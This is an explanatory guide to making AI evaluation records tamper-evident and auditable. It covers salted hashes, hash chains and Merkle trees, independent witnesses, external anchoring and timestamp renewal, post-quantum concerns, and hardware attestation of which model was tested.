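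Unusual numbers need a rule too. UK AISI's *Log Files*, the manual for logs from its open-source testing software Inspect, warns that the logs can contain infinity or "not a number". Python can read these values, but the standard parsers in web browsers cannot. Inspect can also store the same log as text or as a compressed file, and the two have different hashes. The shop can avoid most of these problems by hashing the file exactly as stored and never converting that copy.

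The record should include the version of its own format. If the shop adds a field for grader settings next year, older records will lack it, and the auditor's software has to apply the rules that were in force when the shop made those records.

A hash also fails to hide short or predictable content. If the shop publishes the hash of a file that contains only "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. An eight-digit order number takes at most 100 million tries, which is easy for an ordinary computer. The solution is to add a salt, a long random number, before hashing:

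h = H(salt ‖ record),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two together. A 128-bit salt has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try. Each record needs its own salt, because otherwise someone who learned the salt from one record could use it to guess the others. The shop gives an auditor the record and its salt, and the auditor recomputes the hash. The salt doesn't let the shop change a "fail" to a "pass" later, because finding a second record and salt with the same hash is practically impossible.

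### Personal data and dangerous material

The shop's transcripts may contain customers' names and addresses, and a frontier developer's could contain instructions for making a weapon. Such material should stay out of the log, so the organisation can encrypt each transcript, store it separately and log only its salted hash. An auditor with permission can then decrypt the transcript and check it against the hash.

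How much to disclose depends on the reader. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need the details of a weakness to fix it. For a test on chemical weapons, the public could see how the testers wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps some invented examples, but not the questions themselves.

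Privacy law can conflict with the need to keep evidence. EU law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need and, with some exceptions, to erase it when people ask. But an auditor may want to see a test transcript years later, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep descriptions and results of evaluations for ten years. These records seldom need to identify a customer, so a company can avoid most of the conflict by replacing real names and addresses with invented ones before the test.

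The lender's problem is harder because it has to compare predictions with what real borrowers did. It can encrypt each borrower's data with a separate key. When it has to erase the data, it can destroy the key and the salt, including any backups of either. The hash stays in the log, but nobody can read the data or use the hash to confirm a guess about them. An auditor can also no longer recheck that borrower's result. The remaining hash may still count as personal data, a legal question the lender should settle in advance.

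The lender should log the date and legal reason for every deletion, because otherwise a company could use privacy as an excuse to destroy evidence of its worst failures.

### Existing formats

Inspect's logs are the closest existing format to a complete technical record, with settings, transcripts, scores and errors. If someone corrects a score, Inspect keeps the original value along with the editor's name and reason. If a run fails and the tester tries again, Inspect creates a new file instead of overwriting the old one. But by default it saves the raw messages to and from the model's supplier only for the first few calls and for errors, so the shop should turn on full logging.

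These logs are not tamper-evident, because anyone with permission to change the file can replace it, including its edit history. UK AISI's *inspect log* also lists commands that exclude answers from a finished log's results or score them as empty attempts. The shop may have good reasons to use these commands, such as a crashed server, but it should hash the original log first and keep both versions.

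Other formats are designed to make results from different testers comparable. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a format that records who ran the test, the model, its settings and how the testers calculated the scores, along with individual answers if available. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes OpenEval, a format for individual questions and answers that requires the test-set version.

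Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, describes a method that produces one piece of evidence per event, always of the same size. The software encodes parts of the event, such as the input, the output and the model's configuration, by fixed rules. It then hashes each part separately and signs the list of hashes. With eight parts and 32-byte hashes, the evidence takes up 256 bytes plus the signature, whether the event was a one-line reply or a long conversation, so an outsider can't guess the kind of event from the size of the evidence.

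Kao proves that nobody can pass off one event's evidence as another's without breaking the hash function. The proof assumes that any two different events differ in at least one encoded part. If the designer leaves out the grader's version, two tests that differ only in their graders produce identical hashes. The procedure adds no random salt, so a part that contains only "pass" or "fail" is easy to guess unless the designer adds one. The signature shows who signed the evidence but can't show that the event happened as described.

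| Format | Contents | Main limit for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect log | Settings, transcripts, scores, errors and edits | No standard fields for the threshold, decision or signatories; anyone with write access can replace the file |
| *Every Eval Ever* | Tester, model, settings and method of scoring | Individual answers only if available |
| OpenEval | Individual questions, answers and scores | The decision needs a separate record |
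| Kao's evidence | Signed hashes of fixed size | Useless without the original event |

The shop could combine two of these approaches by keeping the full Inspect log in restricted storage and having the signatories sign a one-page summary, which is short enough for them to read. The summary would contain the fields from the September table, including a salted hash of the log.

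## Hash chains and Merkle trees: making changes to the record visible

A hash lets an auditor check that a test record has not changed, but only if the auditor can trust the hash. If the shop stores the hash next to the record, an employee can edit the record, compute a new hash and replace the old one.

Suppose the shop had tested its support agent in March, after the supplier changed the model, and the agent had wrongly paid 9 refunds in 1,000 requests. The shop let it run anyway. In November, after a costly fraud, the insurer asks for the test records. A nervous employee, or the management, might now want to change the 9 to a 1, delete the record, move it to an earlier date or insert a backdated test that the agent passed. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider it impractical to stop a dishonest organisation from altering digital records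 in its own custody, so they aim only to make the changes detectable.

### A chain of four records

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If X_i is the record in entry i, the hash of that entry is

C_i = H(C_{i−1} ‖ X_i),

where C_0 is a fixed starting value. The shop's chain has four entries, for January, March, June and September. June's entry contains the hash of March's, and September's contains the hash of June's. No later entry contains the hash of September's, so somebody outside the shop should keep a copy of it.

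An auditor recomputes the hash of each entry and compares it with the copy in the next entry. If an employee changes the 9 in March's entry to a 1, March's hash no longer matches the copy in June's entry. The employee can replace that copy too, but this changes June's hash, which then doesn't match the copy in September's entry.

| What the employee changes | March's hash against the copy in June's entry | June's hash against the copy in September's entry | September's hash against the outside copy |
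|---|---|---|---|
| The March record | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Also the copy in June's entry | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Also the copy in September's entry | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Deleting, inserting or reordering entries breaks a link in the same way, except at the end of the chain. If September's test went badly, the shop can drop that last entry, and the other three still form a valid chain. Only someone with the outside copy of September's hash would notice.

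A hash chain on its own is weak because whoever holds all of it can change an old entry and recompute everything after it. An ordinary computer can do this for a million short entries in seconds. Signatures make this harder for an employee acting alone. If the head of customer service signs every entry, including the hash inside it, the employee also needs her signature on new versions of the March, June and September entries. But an organisation that controls all its signatories can have them sign again.

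An outside copy of the newest hash protects against both, but only for entries that existed when the outsider copied the hash. If an auditor collects a hash once a year, the shop can rewrite this year's results before the next visit.

### A tree of eight records

To connect an old record to the newest hash in a chain, an auditor needs every link in between. A Merkle tree avoids this. The shop hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, called the root. Below, h(1–4) is the hash that covers records 1 to 4.

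```
                        root
                  /              \
         h(1–4)                      h(5–8)
        /      \                    /      \
  h(1–2)        h(3–4)        h(5–6)        h(7–8)
   /   \         /   \         /   \         /   \
h(1)   h(2)   h(3)   h(4)   h(5)   h(6)   h(7)   h(8)
```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs, puts a 0 in front of each record before hashing it and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

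To prove that record 3 is in the log, the shop gives the auditor the record, its position and three hashes: h(4), h(1–2) and h(5–8). These three hashes are the inclusion proof. The auditor, who already has the root, checks the proof as follows.

1. Hash record 3: h(3) = H(0 ‖ X₃).
2. Add the first hash from the proof: h(3–4) = H(1 ‖ h(3) ‖ h(4)).
3. Add the second: h(1–4) = H(1 ‖ h(1–2) ‖ h(3–4)).
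4. Add the third: root = H(1 ‖ h(1–4) ‖ h(5–8)).
5. Compare the result with the root obtained earlier.

If the two match, record 3 is the same record the shop had in that position when it computed the root. The auditor has not seen the other seven records, and if the shop salted them, the hashes do not reveal their contents.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a million records needs about 20, or 640 bytes if each hash has 32 bytes. Crosby and Wallach built a prototype and tried it on a log of 80 million events, where it could prove that any one event was present with about 3 KB of data. With a chain, the proof would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. (The bare minimum for a tree of that size is 27 hashes. The prototype's proofs were longer partly because they also included a path to the newest event.)

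The shop doesn't need a tree for its test summaries. It would produce about 40 a year on the schedule calculated earlier, and an auditor can easily check a whole chain of that length. A tree is more useful for the transcripts, since September's test alone produced 1,009. If the shop builds a tree from them and puts the root in the test record, an auditor can check any conversation with about ten hashes.

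### Proving that a later log extends an earlier one

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the Merkle tree with a given root. An auditor who returns months later also wants to know whether the old records have changed, and a consistency proof can establish this without the auditor rechecking them.

Suppose the log had six records at the last visit. Its root was then

old root = H(1 ‖ h(1–4) ‖ h(5–6)).

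The log now has eight records and a new root. The shop supplies h(1–4), h(5–6) and h(7–8). The auditor first combines h(1–4) with h(5–6), which should give the old root. The auditor then combines h(5–6) with h(7–8) to get h(5–8). Combining h(1–4) with h(5–8) should give the new root.

Both calculations use the same h(1–4) and h(5–6), so the first six records must be the same in both logs. If the shop had changed record 3 between the visits, h(1–4) would have changed too, and no single value of h(1–4) would give both the old root and the new one.

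A consistency proof for a million records has at most 21 hashes. The auditor needs to keep only the root and the number of records between visits.

### Signed roots and split views

If the proof fails, the shop could still deny that it ever issued the old root. The operator of a log therefore signs each root together with the log's size and the time. Two signed roots with different values for the same log size prove that the log is inconsistent. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an explanation of how such logs work, the operator can disown these roots only by claiming that someone else took over its system. The operator supplies the signed time itself, so a log also needs a timestamp from an outside source.

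Even with signatures, the shop could keep two logs, one with the failed March test for its auditor and one without it for its insurer. This is called a split view. Each reader's proofs would succeed because each log is consistent with itself. The shop would have to keep both logs going forever, since each reader expects later roots to extend the earlier ones. Comparing roots once would expose the split, but the auditor and insurer may never do so. Laurie and colleagues leave the method of comparison undefined, and accept that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until someone solves this problem.

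Independent witnesses are the usual remedy. A witness is a service, run by an outside party, that stores the latest root it has seen from each log. When the shop wants a signature on a new root, it sends the witness a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the new log extends the old one. Readers reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures. As Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out, witnesses do not examine the log's contents, so their signatures do not show whether a test result is genuine.

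The number of signatures that readers require matters a great deal. If there are n witnesses and readers require q signatures, two conflicting roots can both qualify only if at least

2q − n

witnesses sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. With two signatures out of three, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. With three out of ten, the shop needs no dishonest witnesses at all, because it can send one version to three of them and the other version to three others. A low threshold is still attractive, because the log keeps working when some witnesses are offline. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, recommends that anyone who inspects the full log should then periodically get signatures from at least eight of the ten. Any eight must include at least one of the three that signed for an ordinary reader.

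Valsorda used 43 lines of code to add witnesses to a small log, and they delayed it by less than a second. Public witnesses sign for free, but their networks are still young. Transparency.dev reports that custodians hold 15 dedicated witness devices, but a single Google team, TrustFabric, vouches for all of them. TrustFabric and IPng, an independent operator, both run witnesses for testing and describe their production versions as unfinished. The shop could instead ask its auditor, its insurer and its bank to act as witnesses. Each would need to store only one root, and an insurer has a financial reason to refuse a false one.

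### What Certificate Transparency has caught

The largest working example of these methods is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A browser uses a certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, and one careless authority can endanger any site. In August 2011, attackers used a false certificate for google.com to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The article *Certificate Transparency* reports that the authority, DigiNotar, had known of a break-in for more than a month and that the attackers obtained at least 531 false certificates.

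A site's owner can search public logs for certificates it never requested. Google found one for google.com that a Symantec-owned authority had issued on 14 September 2015, and announced it four days later in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015). Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) describes how Google found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec then did another audit and found 164 more certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

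This is good evidence that outsiders with access to a log can find what a company's own investigation missed. But at the time, Google's browser required logging for only one class of certificate, and Sleevi thinks wider logging might have revealed the problem sooner. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

The logs have also contained false certificates that their victim overlooked. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare. All twelve were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs such logs itself and offers its customers alerts about suspicious certificates, but it noticed these only after outsiders reported them in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates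 for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that its system did not send alerts for certificates of this type, and that it had not switched on alerts for all its own domains because there were too many to review. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but it called the detection lucky because the authority could have left the certificates out of the logs and most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 would still have accepted them.

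The Certificate Transparency project recommends tamper-evident logs for compliance records on its website, but warns that people often put everything in the log and stop there. The shop could make the same mistake by logging every test and assuming that someone will look. It should name a person outside the testing team to read each new entry, and keep the log short enough for that person to read properly.

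### When an honest log fails

Log operators can sign inconsistent roots by accident as well as through dishonesty. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of which ended the log. In four cases, an operator signed inconsistent roots by accident. The causes were a botched database recovery, a signing key reused for a test log, and a test log connected to live data, which ruined two logs at once. Ayer attributes only one of the 23 failures to a security breach.

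In June 2021, Ayer's monitoring service calculated a root from the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022 and found that it did not match the signed one. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) traces the mismatch to one entry whose hash had changed by one bit before the operator signed the root, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The operator could not repair the log, because finding a different entry that produced the faulty hash is practically impossible and it could not issue a second root for the same number of entries. Web users noticed nothing, because browsers require certificates to be in more than one log.

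A failed check therefore proves that something changed, but not that anyone cheated. This is a risk for the shop because an auditor can't distinguish a lost transcript from one that the shop destroyed on purpose. Valsorda makes the same point about his own log, and saves the original data before adding its hash. The shop should do the same and keep a second copy elsewhere. If a record is wrong, the shop should correct it in a new entry and leave the old one unchanged.

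### What a log cannot show

A log can reveal later changes to a record, but not whether the record was true when it was entered. If the tester writes 1 instead of 9 in March before the record enters the log, every later check will pass. Crosby and Wallach accept this limit, and promise only that nobody can secretly hide or change an event after it is correctly entered. The log still makes lying harder, because the tester has to lie before knowing which results will matter. If the shop logs hashes of the transcripts at the same time, the tester also has to forge the transcripts.

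An auditor also cannot tell from the log alone whether the shop entered every test, because a test that never entered the chain leaves no broken link. Certificate Transparency addresses this problem by having browsers reject certificates without proof of logging. *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) notes that certificate authorities could otherwise leave bad certificates out of the log. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned successor that makes logging part of the certificate itself.

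AI testing has no equivalent of the browser. The shop could program its release software to reject any version of the agent without a logged pass, but the shop could still leave failed tests out of the log, and the auditor would have to find them.

A valid inclusion proof can also mislead a reader who asks for nothing else. The shop could send its insurer the record of January's successful test, with a valid proof, and not mention the failure in March. Valsorda says of his own log that a proof shows that an entry is present, not that it is the latest. The insurer should ask for every entry up to the newest signed root.

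Finally, hash functions become insecure over time. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but by 2017 researchers could produce two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Records that a developer has to keep for ten years could outlast the log's hash function. Laurie and colleagues do not allow a log to switch functions, so the operator has to freeze it and start a new one. The developer should rehash all the old records with the new function and enter the result in the new log before the old function fails, because afterwards nobody could be sure that the old records were the originals.

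## Anchoring the record outside the organisation

An organisation can rewrite its whole log without being detected unless someone outside the organisation holds an earlier hash of it. Anchoring means storing such a hash, usually the log's root hash, with a party or system the organisation doesn't control.

If the shop anchors its log on 31 March, nobody there can later hide a change to the failed March test by recomputing the log's hashes, because the new root for that date won't match the anchored one.

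From 1995, a company called Surety anchored its customers' documents by printing a weekly hash of them in the classified pages of the *New York Times*. A forger would have had to alter the newspaper in every library that kept it. A typical root is only 32 bytes long, so it can still be printed on paper. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* gives the example of handing someone a hash in person.

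### What an anchor proves

An anchor proves that a record existed no later than the moment of anchoring, but the record could be much older. To show that it is not, the shop can include a fresh public random value. NIST's randomness beacon, for example, issues a new 512-bit value every minute. Nobody could have known the value for 09:00 on 3 September in advance, so a file that contains it must be newer than that. If the shop anchors the file at 17:00, then

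09:00 ≤ time the file was made ≤ 17:00.

This dates the file but not necessarily the test. The shop could have tested the agent in August and copied the results into a new file in September. To date the test as well, the shop can use the random value to choose 1,000 requests from a pool of 10,000. It could still have run all 10,000 in August, but that would cost ten times as much, and it still couldn't have picked only the requests that the agent handled well.

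An anchor alone also doesn't prevent a split view. In March, the shop could anchor one log that includes the failed test and another that omits it, then decide in November which to show its insurer. Both would have a genuine March date. To rule this out, the auditor needs a complete list of the roots the shop has lodged, or a witness that signs only one history. The options below differ in whether they provide either.

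### Trusted timestamps

RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes how to get a signed timestamp.

1. The shop sends the root to a timestamping authority, along with a random number that ties the reply to this request.
2. The authority adds the time and a serial number, and signs the result.
3. The shop checks the signature and the random number, then stores the timestamp.
4. Later, an auditor recomputes the root from the records, compares it with the one in the timestamp and checks the authority's signature.

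This takes seconds, and the authority never sees the records. The auditor has to trust that the authority's clock was right, that nobody stole its signing key and that the authority did not backdate anything as a favour.

Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, a court cannot refuse an ordinary timestamp as evidence merely because it is electronic. If the timestamp is qualified, meaning it comes from a provider that national authorities supervise, the court must also presume that its date is accurate and that the data have not changed since. An insurer that disputed the date of a test would have to prove the date wrong. The presumption doesn't cover whether the test result was correct.

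The standard does not require the timestamping authority to publish what it has signed, so the shop can have two versions of a record timestamped and later throw away the timestamp for the one it no longer likes. It could reassure its auditor by forwarding each timestamp on the day it arrives.

### Public logs and SCITT

The shop can also submit its root to a public transparency log. Certificate Transparency logs accept only certificates, but software developers use a more general log called Rekor to record signed hashes. The log returns a proof that it contains the entry, and anyone who monitors the log can look for every entry signed with the shop's key. The auditor and the shop should agree on that key in advance, or the shop could sign its second version with a different one. The log also needs witnesses, in case its operator creates a split view.

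SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a design from the Internet Engineering Task Force, adds rules about what may enter the log.

1. The issuer, here the shop, signs a statement such as "test record 14 has this hash".
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks the signature and applies its registration policy, a set of conditions for accepting entries.
3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof.
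4. The shop stores the receipt with the statement. An auditor can then check both without contacting the service.

The registration policy could be very useful for AI tests because it could let a service refuse any result unless the issuer had already registered the test plan. The service can't verify that a result is true, but the issuer's signature would make it hard to deny having submitted a false one. Somebody would have to run such a service, though, and auditors would have to insist on its use.

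### Blockchains and the case for witnesses

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and no single party controls. Bitcoin's blocks of transactions form a hash chain, and computers compete to add the next block by computing an enormous number of hashes. To change an old block, a forger would have to redo this work for that block and all later ones, faster than the rest of the network adds new blocks.

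To anchor a log, the shop puts the log's root in a Bitcoin transaction. A new block appears about every ten minutes, and cautious users wait for about six blocks. Block timestamps are imprecise, since the network accepts blocks dated up to two hours ahead, but they are accurate enough for most test records. The shop can avoid paying for its own transaction by using a service such as OpenTimestamps, which combines many users' hashes in a Merkle tree and puts only the root on the blockchain.

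Critics argue that a few independent witnesses can give the same assurance more cheaply. A witness can sign within a second, for free, and will not sign a second version of the same log, whereas both versions could be recorded on Bitcoin. Kao notes that ledgers often have unpredictable fees, and designed his evidence format to work with any outside system that can store a short hash.

The witnesses can be reliable as a group even if no single one is. Suppose the shop uses five witnesses and readers require four signatures. For readers to accept two conflicting roots, at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If each witness independently had a 5% chance of being willing to do that, the chance that three or more were willing would be about 0.1%.

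The reply is that real witnesses are seldom independent. The shop's auditor, insurer and bank all do business with it, and a single court order could bind every witness in one country. Even a 1% chance of an event that compromised all five at once would make the total risk about ten times higher. A witness can also close or lose its data within ten years, while thousands of computers hold complete copies of Bitcoin's history. Bitcoin fees hardly matter if one transaction covers a month of records.

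Witnesses are probably enough for the shop, because three outside organisations are unlikely to risk their reputations over a refund bot. A frontier developer's records could matter in a dispute with a government, so it makes sense to add a monthly blockchain anchor to its witnesses. A private blockchain that a company runs with its own contractors is not an anchor, because the company can persuade the contractors to rewrite it.

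### Deposit with an auditor or regulator

The simplest option is to email each root to the auditor, who stores it where the shop can't reach it. The auditor then has the complete list and would notice two roots for the same day. But this option relies entirely on the auditor, whom the shop pays.

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a regulator to accept roots, but a frontier developer could print its newest root in reports it already sends, such as its Model Report to the EU's AI Office or its quarterly summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. This would cost nothing, but the gaps between reports are too long for these reports to be the only anchor.

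| Option | Whom the auditor must trust | Delay | Cost | What outsiders can learn | Legal standing in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary timestamp | One authority | Seconds | Free or very low | The authority sees a hash and the time of the request | Courts cannot reject it merely for being electronic |
| Qualified timestamp | One supervised authority | Seconds | Usually a small fee | The same | Presumption of accurate date and unchanged data |
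| Public log or SCITT service | The operator, with witnesses as a check | Seconds to a day | Free if an existing log accepts the entry | Often who submitted each entry, and when | Ordinary evidence, unless a qualified provider runs it as a qualified ledger |
| Public blockchain | No single party, but most of the computing power must be honest | About an hour, or several with a shared service | Free through a shared service, otherwise a variable fee | Only a hash, if the service combines it with others | Ordinary evidence |
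| Deposit | The auditor or regulator | Usually the same day | Staff time | The recipient sees how often roots arrive | Ordinary evidence, supported by the recipient's testimony |

Even a hash can reveal information through its timing. If the shop anchors only after tests, a burst of entries on a Sunday night suggests an emergency. Anchoring on a fixed schedule hides such bursts.

### How often to anchor

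Records made since the last anchor can still be rewritten without detection. If the shop anchors every A days, a new record stays exposed for up to A days, or A/2 on average. With monthly anchors, the managers who saw March's bad result could have had weeks to change or discard it undetected.

Frequent anchoring is cheap because one root covers any number of records. If a qualified timestamp costs $0.20, daily anchoring would cost $73 a year and hourly anchoring $1,752. The support agent's drift checks, at $2,000 every two weeks, cost $52,000 a year, so hourly anchoring would add about 3% to that.

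Anchoring at the right points in a test matters more than the routine schedule. The test software should anchor the plan before the test starts, and the transcripts and scores as soon as it ends, before anyone has read them. This leaves only a few minutes in which someone could change the record unnoticed.

The shop should also anchor on days when it tests nothing. Each anchor should include the number of records in the log, so that a run of unchanged roots shows that the log gained no entries. If the shop later inserted a successful test dated 10 March, the log would no longer match the anchor from 11 March. The auditor should expect a root every day and ask why if one doesn't arrive, since otherwise an employee could switch the anchoring off for a week unnoticed.

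| System | Routine anchor | Extra anchors | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Monthly | None | An ordinary timestamp, forwarded to the auditor |
| Support agent | Daily | Before and after each test | Witnesses, plus a qualified timestamp |
| Loan model | Daily | Before and after each test | A qualified timestamp and a deposit with the auditor |
| Frontier model | Hourly | Before and after each evaluation, and before each release | Witnesses hourly, a qualified timestamp daily and a public blockchain monthly |

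The summariser has about six routine tests a year, and nobody has much reason to falsify them. For the loan model, the lender should anchor its log of predictions as well as its test records. Borrowers can take a year to default, and by then a lender might be tempted to raise the predicted risk of those who did. Weekly anchors would be enough to prevent that, but daily ones cost little more and also cover complaints that arrive within days. A frontier developer needs the shortest interval between anchors because it may decide on a release within hours of seeing a result.

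### Keeping evidence valid for ten years

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to keep evaluation results for at least ten years, but the signature on a timestamp may not remain trustworthy that long. If someone learns to forge the timestamping authority's signature, they can create a timestamp with any date. An auditor could then no longer distinguish a genuine 2026 timestamp from one forged in 2033.

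The solution is to put a new timestamp on the old one while the old one is still trustworthy. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, sets out how to do this. If T₀ is the first timestamp, the renewal is

T₁ = timestamp(H(T₀)),

where the authority signs T₁ with a newer algorithm. An auditor in 2036 works backwards. T₁ is still secure, and it shows that T₀ existed in, say, 2027. Nobody could forge T₀'s signature in 2027, so T₀ is genuine and its root existed in 2026. The developer can repeat this as often as necessary, but each renewal has to happen before the previous algorithm fails. A renewal made too late proves only that the records existed on the day of the renewal.

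Renewing a timestamp doesn't require access to the records. Replacing an ageing hash function does, because the developer has to hash every record again. RFC 4998 combines each record with its earlier timestamps. If d is the record, E its existing chain of timestamps and H′ the new hash function, the new tree contains

H′( H′(d) ‖ H′(E) ).

This ties the old dates to the new hashes, and one new timestamp can cover the whole archive. The developer should also store the authority's certificates and proof that they were valid at the time, since the authority may no longer exist in 2036. The developer can pay an archiving service to do all this. A 2024 amendment to the eIDAS Regulation created qualified archiving services, and data are presumed to have stayed intact while in their care.

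The US timetable already made a renewal likely within ten years. Most current signatures use RSA or elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's plan to replace both with post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist such a computer. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). A developer that must keep a record from December 2026 for ten years would still be keeping it after both dates.

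### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

That timetable now looks too slow. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

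*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 6 December that neither the companies nor the US government had disclosed whether the affected standards were completely broken or only weaker than expected. NIST is preparing a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

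The best clues about which keys are weak come from what other organisations are avoiding. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) examines advice issued by the US National Security Agency (NSA) on 2 December, which tells organisations to look for several kinds of elliptic curve, including the widely used P-256, but does not flag RSA. Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, which fits this inference. But *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that Chrome will still accept P-256 keys for individual websites, and that outsiders have no idea what an attack would cost.

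A keeper of long-lived records can act before knowing the answer. The first step is to find out which algorithm signs each timestamp, log root and record, and renew anything that relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve. One new timestamp can cover the whole archive, so an unnecessary renewal wastes very little. The new timestamp should use ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards. If the provider doesn't offer it yet, Valsorda considers RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the larger P-384 curve acceptable as a stopgap.

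Some providers may take years to stop using the P-256 elliptic curve. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, found it in 16 of the 19 root certificates behind US caller ID, and those 16 remain valid until 2035 or later.

Renewing a timestamp doesn't prove that the old signature was genuine. The joint statement says the weaknesses "have always existed", so someone else may have found them earlier and kept quiet. If the shop renews a January 2026 timestamp this December, the renewal proves that the record existed in December. The January date still depends on nobody having been able to forge the signature in between, which is a safe assumption for a refund bot.

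This assumption is less safe in the case of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have to keep test records and now know of weaknesses that their auditors do not. There is no sign that either has forged anything, and the attack may be impractical. Even so, an auditor of either company should prefer evidence that does not depend on signatures, such as a root that the auditor received and stored at the time, because breaking an elliptic curve would not change that copy.

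Hash functions are probably unaffected, but this is also an inference. The NSA's list contains only public-key methods, the family that includes RSA and elliptic curves. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, SLH-DSA, is built from hash functions such as SHA-256, so a serious flaw in these would probably affect it too. But some attacks on a hash function would compromise a test log without breaking SLH-DSA. If someone found a practical way to create two files with the same SHA-256 hash, a dishonest organisation could prepare a "pass" and a "fail" in advance, anchor their shared hash and choose between them later.

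The newer algorithms may not last either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with one of its models, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a serious candidate for NIST standardisation, but it is not one of the finished standards. For records that have to last ten years, it is therefore worth getting two timestamps at each renewal, one signed with ML-DSA and one with SLH-DSA. The security of the two schemes depends on different mathematics, so a forger would have to break both.

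## Proving which model was tested

An intact, anchored record can still describe the wrong model. A frontier developer could test a very cautious version of its model, anchor the results within minutes, and then release a version that refuses far less. Every hash would still match. The developer could even skip the test and anchor 1,000 invented transcripts. Hiring an outside tester solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator can't confirm that customers get the model it tested (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

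Stronger evidence can come from hardware that reports what it ran, or from a mathematical proof that particular weights produced a particular answer.

### Hardware that reports what it ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what runs inside. When the TEE starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed statement is called an attestation.

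For a safety test, the software inside the TEE also hashes the model and the test questions, runs the test, and has the chip sign everything together:

attestation = signature over (H(software), H(model), H(test), result).

If the developer later swapped the model or improved the score, the signature would no longer match. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks: that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the hashes match a list of approved versions, and that the attestation contains a random number the checker just sent. Without that number, the developer could reuse an old attestation.

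### Attestable Audits

A developer may not want to give an auditor its model's weights, and the auditor may not want to reveal its test questions in case the developer trains on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to run the test without either side sharing these with the other.

1. Prepare the model. If it is too large for the testing TEE, the developer loads it into another TEE, which compresses it and signs the hashes of both versions.
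2. Run the audit. The developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes the overall result in a public log, with an attestation.
3. Serve the model. A TEE loads the model for customers only if its hash matches the earlier attestations. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the question, the answer and the test result.

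The design has six security goals:

- model verifiability: the attestation identifies the weights and code;
- audit verifiability: the result belongs to an approved version of the test;
- confidentiality: neither the weights nor the test questions leak;
- transparency: anyone can rebuild and inspect the software that ran the test;
- statelessness: nothing from one session remains for the next;
- output verifiability: customers can confirm that an answer came from the audited model.

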